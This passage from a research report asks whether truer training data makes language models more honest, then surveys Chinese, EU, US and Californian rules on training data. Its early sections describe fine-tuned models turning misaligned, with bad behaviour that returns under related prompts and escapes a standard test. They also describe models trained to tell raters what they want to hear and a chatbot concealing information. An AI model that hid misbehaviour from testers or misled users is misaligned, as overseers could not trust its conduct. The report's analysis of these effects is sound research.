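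Adding good examples weakens the effect but doesn't reliably remove it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing unrelated chat with bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. Dilution may also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, varying the share that were misaligned. Mixing in good recipes could suppress the bad behaviour on ordinary questions, but it returned when a prompt mentioned something related to the bad examples, such as a fishing trip. The bad behaviour was more frequent when more of the recipes were bad. With 20% bad recipes, GPT-4o did as well on TruthfulQA as it had before fine-tuning, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the problem.

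### Mistakes in documents and mistakes by the assistant

Yang found factual errors in 1.81% of web pages. Although this is more than the 1% of bad examples that made models dishonest, it doesn't show that the web makes models dishonest in the same way.

During pretraining, a model predicts documents that people wrote. If a forum post recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the model learns what people post on forums. It can predict the post without becoming careless itself, and the next document may come from a pharmacist. In fine-tuning, the same advice appears as the assistant's own reply to a user. Thousands of such replies could teach the model a narrow habit, such as getting doses wrong, or a general one of giving bad advice. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that it learns some of both. Similarly, when Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on untruthful answers to some questions,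 it became less truthful about others.

The studies of planted pretraining text are consistent with this contrast but don't establish it. For instance, Graf and colleagues measured whether models favoured a promoted company, and Churina and colleagues measured whether models repeated particular falsehoods. Neither group tested whether the models had become less honest in general.

The contrast is also weaker than it used to be, because the web now contains many conversations with chatbots. A page on which an assistant confidently invents a court case gives a model a false statement about the law and also shows it how assistants behave. Such pages may affect a model's honesty more than pages that get a date wrong.

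False beliefs from pretraining could also affect honesty indirectly. Suppose a model has learned from the web that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the people who rate its answers in post-training know that the capital is Canberra. They will reward it for answering "Canberra", which it represents as false. One such case would hardly matter, but thousands might teach a model to say what raters want to hear instead of what it believes. A truer corpus would reduce these conflicts but not remove them all, because raters have misconceptions too, and a model that knows better can be rewarded for repeating them. This mechanism is plausible, but these experiments do not test it.

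### Setting honesty in post-training

The studies of wrong advice also support the rival view that a model's honesty depends mainly on post-training. If 6,000 examples can spoil the behaviour of a model trained on trillions of tokens, perhaps a similar number of good examples can secure good behaviour, whatever the corpus contains.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on that test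 but not in separate audits.

These results suggest that a model can become better behaved without changing the facts in its corpus. But the helpful documents and stories complicate the contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning, since a story is not an assistant's reply to a user. A model can apparently learn how to behave from reading about AI systems, so a developer who wanted to improve honesty through the corpus might get further by adding such text than by correcting factual errors, such as wrong dates for battles.

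However, good behaviour learned in post-training may not always carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that it did with some methods but not with one, and developers may use a method of the second kind without realising it. As the hidden effects of the bad recipes show, a model can behave well on every question a tester thinks to ask and still behave badly in a setting that nobody tried.

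Even if post-training sometimes fails to make a model honest, that alone is no reason to expect truer training data to succeed. Training the shop chatbot on more accurate pages about heaters would only have given it more information to conceal.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied only the truth of a pretraining corpus and then measured honesty. Krestnikov varied the truth of the text that small models learned from, but measured which answers the models preferred. Cho varied the truth of the answers used in fine-tuning and mostly measured accuracy. A study that varied only the truth of the pretraining corpus and measured honesty would need several things that are hard to combine.

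To create matched corpora, an editor would have to produce two or more versions of every page with the same style, length and subjects, differing only in whether certain claims are true. Each fact would also have to appear equally often in every version, because changing the number of facts seen only once would itself alter the error rate. Scattered mistakes and consistent false stories should go into separate versions, since models learn them differently. Separate versions should also contain different amounts of error, including none. Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model formed no truth direction when all its training text was true, and a model without one might be harder to train to be honest.

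Each version of the model would need identical post-training, repeated several times to rule out chance. Before post-training, a model continues whatever document it is given and has no settled voice of its own, so researchers can't easily test its honesty. It would also be useful to repeat the comparison with a small share of wrong advice added to the post-training data, to see whether a truer corpus makes a model more resistant to it.

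To measure honesty separately from accuracy, researchers would first have to establish what each model treats as true by asking neutral questions in many forms. They would then give the model a reason to mislead, such as an operator's instruction to protect sales, and count how often its answers changed. A model that had learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, and still said so under this pressure, would count as honest despite being wrong.

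Without this separation, the results would be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on a clean corpus represents the correct answer to 900 of 1,000 questions, and one trained on an uncleaned corpus does so for 800. Under pressure, both give the answer they represent as true 70% of the time. The first model then gives about 630 true answers and the second about 560. A test that counted only true answers would score the first model seven percentage points higher, although the two are equally honest.

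Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity would be an unsafe shortcut. The classifier in the belief-filter experiment learned from claims labelled with the help of Wikipedia. A similar classifier trained for this study might learn to detect what Wikipedia supports, and it would then misjudge exactly the beliefs a model had picked up from the altered pages.

A large laboratory could manage the computing required. At Nguyen and colleagues' estimated rate, writing two versions of a 100-billion-token corpus would take about a week on 1,000 H100 chips. Training billion-parameter models on them would require more computing, and the editor would also need a reliable way to identify true claims. For this purpose, though, it could work with a limited set of facts that people had already checked.

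## What laws require of training data

China's 2023 measures on generative AI, the European Union's AI Act and data protection law, a US order on federal purchasing, and a California disclosure law all affect training data or the answers models give. None of them requires a developer to show that the statements in a general-purpose corpus are true.

| Rule | What it governs | Who judges truth | What satisfies it |
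|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures and safety standard | Data and outputs | The provider, then state regulators | Filtering records, and samples that pass a test for listed risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data | The provider, then national authorities | Not settled, because the technical standards are late |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disclosure | Nobody | A published summary |
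| EU data protection law | Personal data, including in outputs | Data protection authorities and courts | Reasonable steps to correct or delete errors |
| US purchasing order | Outputs | The agency buying the model | The vendor's documents and a way to report bad answers |
| California's AB 2013 | Disclosure | Nobody | A summary on the developer's website |

### China's test of a corpus

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public. Providers must take effective steps to "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data", both in pretraining and in later training. No other law in the table makes truth a goal for the whole corpus. The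 Interim Measures require providers to improve the data but don't set a level of accuracy it must reach.

Regulators can require a provider to explain where its data came from and how people labelled it. If a provider breaks the rules and other laws set no penalty, regulators can warn it or order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), describes how to test a corpus. It has been in effect since 1 November 2025 and works as follows:

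1. Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. The provider repeats the check on what it has collected.
2. The provider filters all the data, using keywords, classifiers or manual spot checks.
3. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images. At least 96% must pass.
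4. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

A sample of 4,000 items is large enough for a corpus of any size if the items are chosen at random. A corpus with 4.5% bad items would pass the manual check only about 7% of the time, while one with 3.5% would pass about 96% of the time. But a corpus the size of FineWeb could pass with about 600 million bad pages.

The test mostly checks for banned content. The standard defines illegal and unhealthy information by a list of 29 risks, which include subversion, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. One of the 29 is "false and harmful information". A page that named Sydney as the capital of Australia would presumably pass, because the mistake is harmless. An accurate news report could fail if the checker thought it harmed China's national image, another of the listed risks.

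The standard lists inaccuracy as a separate risk for specialised services, such as those that give medical or financial information. It defines inaccurate content as content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", which would exclude many popular misconceptions.

Inaccuracy is also a small part of the tests of a model's answers. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, but as few as 20 of these have to be about gross inaccuracy. Providers must also use technical measures to reduce errors, but the suggested assessment only checks that these measures exist.

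The standard is stricter about the labelled examples that developers use to teach a model particular tasks. If a spot check finds inaccurate content in a batch, people must label the batch again. If it finds illegal content, the provider must discard the whole batch.

The Chinese approach has the advantage of giving developers a definite procedure that works on trillions of tokens. They could also use the same sampling design to estimate how much of the data is true. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid their annotators, checking 4,000 claims would cost $30,000, though the annotators would probably leave many claims undecided.

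The main criticism is that the state decides which data fails. Georgetown University's translators wrote in their introduction to the 2024 version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that some of the risks it lists were "specific to the tightly censored Chinese internet". The state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found in an open corpus would probably pass a test designed by the same state. The translators also question how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 version while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

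### Error-free data under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

This makes sense for a table of exam results, where an error is a grade that differs from the one the examiner gave, but it is harder to apply to a novel or a forum post. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so Article 10 does not normally cover its training data. If a company builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model, it is unclear whether the duty extends to the text used to pretrain that model.

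Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Union's *EU AI Act* originally set the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were not ready. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the standards will set out how providers can comply. Until the standards appear, developers will not know exactly how much checking "free of errors" requires.

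Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The duties for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 regulation did not postpone them. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to do so. The power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

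The summary follows an official template that covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not whether the content is accurate. For example, a reader may learn little about accuracy from SpaceXAI's brief description of the text used to train Grok 4.6.

The 2026 regulation does mention data cleaning, but for a different purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The regulation lists data cleaning as one possible safeguard.

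The Act sensibly applies its strictest duty where a wrong entry can lose someone a job or a loan, and it requires developers to reduce errors only "to the best extent possible", not to reach perfection. But that duty mostly doesn't apply to the corpora chatbots learn from, for which the Act requires only disclosure.

### False statements about people

The accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever processes the data must take every reasonable step to correct or delete any that is inaccurate given its purpose. The principle covers only information about identifiable living people, so a model's error about Australia's capital would not breach it.

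Italy's data protection authority applied the principle to a chatbot in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI restored the service in Italy a month later, after making several changes, including letting people request the deletion of inaccurate information about themselves. OpenAI said that correcting the information was technically impossible at the time.

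In May 2024, a task force of European regulators distinguished the data that goes into ChatGPT from the answers that come out. It accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate facts. But it said the GDPR's accuracy principle still applies because users are likely to take the answers as accurate, and that warning them about possible errors is not enough to comply.

The privacy group noyb had filed a complaint the month before about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. Removing errors from the training data might not have helped, because a model can invent birthdays even when the data contains no false ones. To comply, a developer may have to make the model either decline to answer or look up the date.

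This law has an advantage over the others because the person concerned usually knows the truth and can often prove it, for example with a birth certificate. No official has to rule on a scientific or political question. But each complaint covers only one person, and blocking every answer about someone suppresses true information along with the false.

### "Truth-seeking" models for US agencies

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan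 judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The principle requires acknowledging uncertainty, so a model that repeated the World Health Organization's March 2020 statement on airborne spread as fact would arguably have breached it, but could have complied by adding that the evidence was incomplete.

The details come from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from vendors:

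- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training to affect factual accuracy, how the model responds when sources conflict, and how it scored on tests of honesty or accuracy. It can ask about features that show the sources of an answer, and about changes made to comply with foreign regulations, which could include a filter designed to pass China's corpus test.

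None of this requires a vendor to hand over its training data or show that the data is true. The agency decides whether the model is truthful enough, and Vought sets no minimum score and names no reference work for judging this. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

The Department of Energy's letter *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies the guidance to the department's own contracts. Unless the budget office extends it, the guidance expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after the EU's first high-risk rules are due to start.

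Its defenders can argue that any customer may insist on truthful answers, and that users care more about the answers than about what is in the training data. But Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get only weak scrutiny. Agencies have to amend those contracts only where practicable, and before extending them. Another worry is that the agencies that judge truth report to a president who takes sides on many disputed questions.

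### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 (2024) has required developers since 1 January 2026 to describe their training data on their websites. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, as well as military and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, copyright, personal information and synthetic data, but accuracy is not one of them. However, developers must state whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. If xAI trained Grok on a corpus it had rewritten to remove falsehoods, it would have to disclose the rewriting.

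xAI is trying to overturn the law. It sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the arguments on both sides. xAI says that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product, which help people compare systems and see where biases might come from.

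In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement of California's law while xAI's lawsuit continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. Lawfare expects the outcome to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

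The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, makes the best case for the law in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about how AI systems work, and that disclosure lets users make informed decisions. The law also avoids an official ruling on what is true, since it requires only a description of the data.

Critics doubt that the descriptions will contain much detail. The law firm ECJ warns that some developers may claim to comply by listing their sources without saying which source each dataset came from. Conventus Law notes that the law specifies no penalties, though Popular AI reports that the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. OpenAI and xAI summarize their data in broad categories, such as public internet data, which could describe a corpus with errors on 1% of its pages or on 20%.
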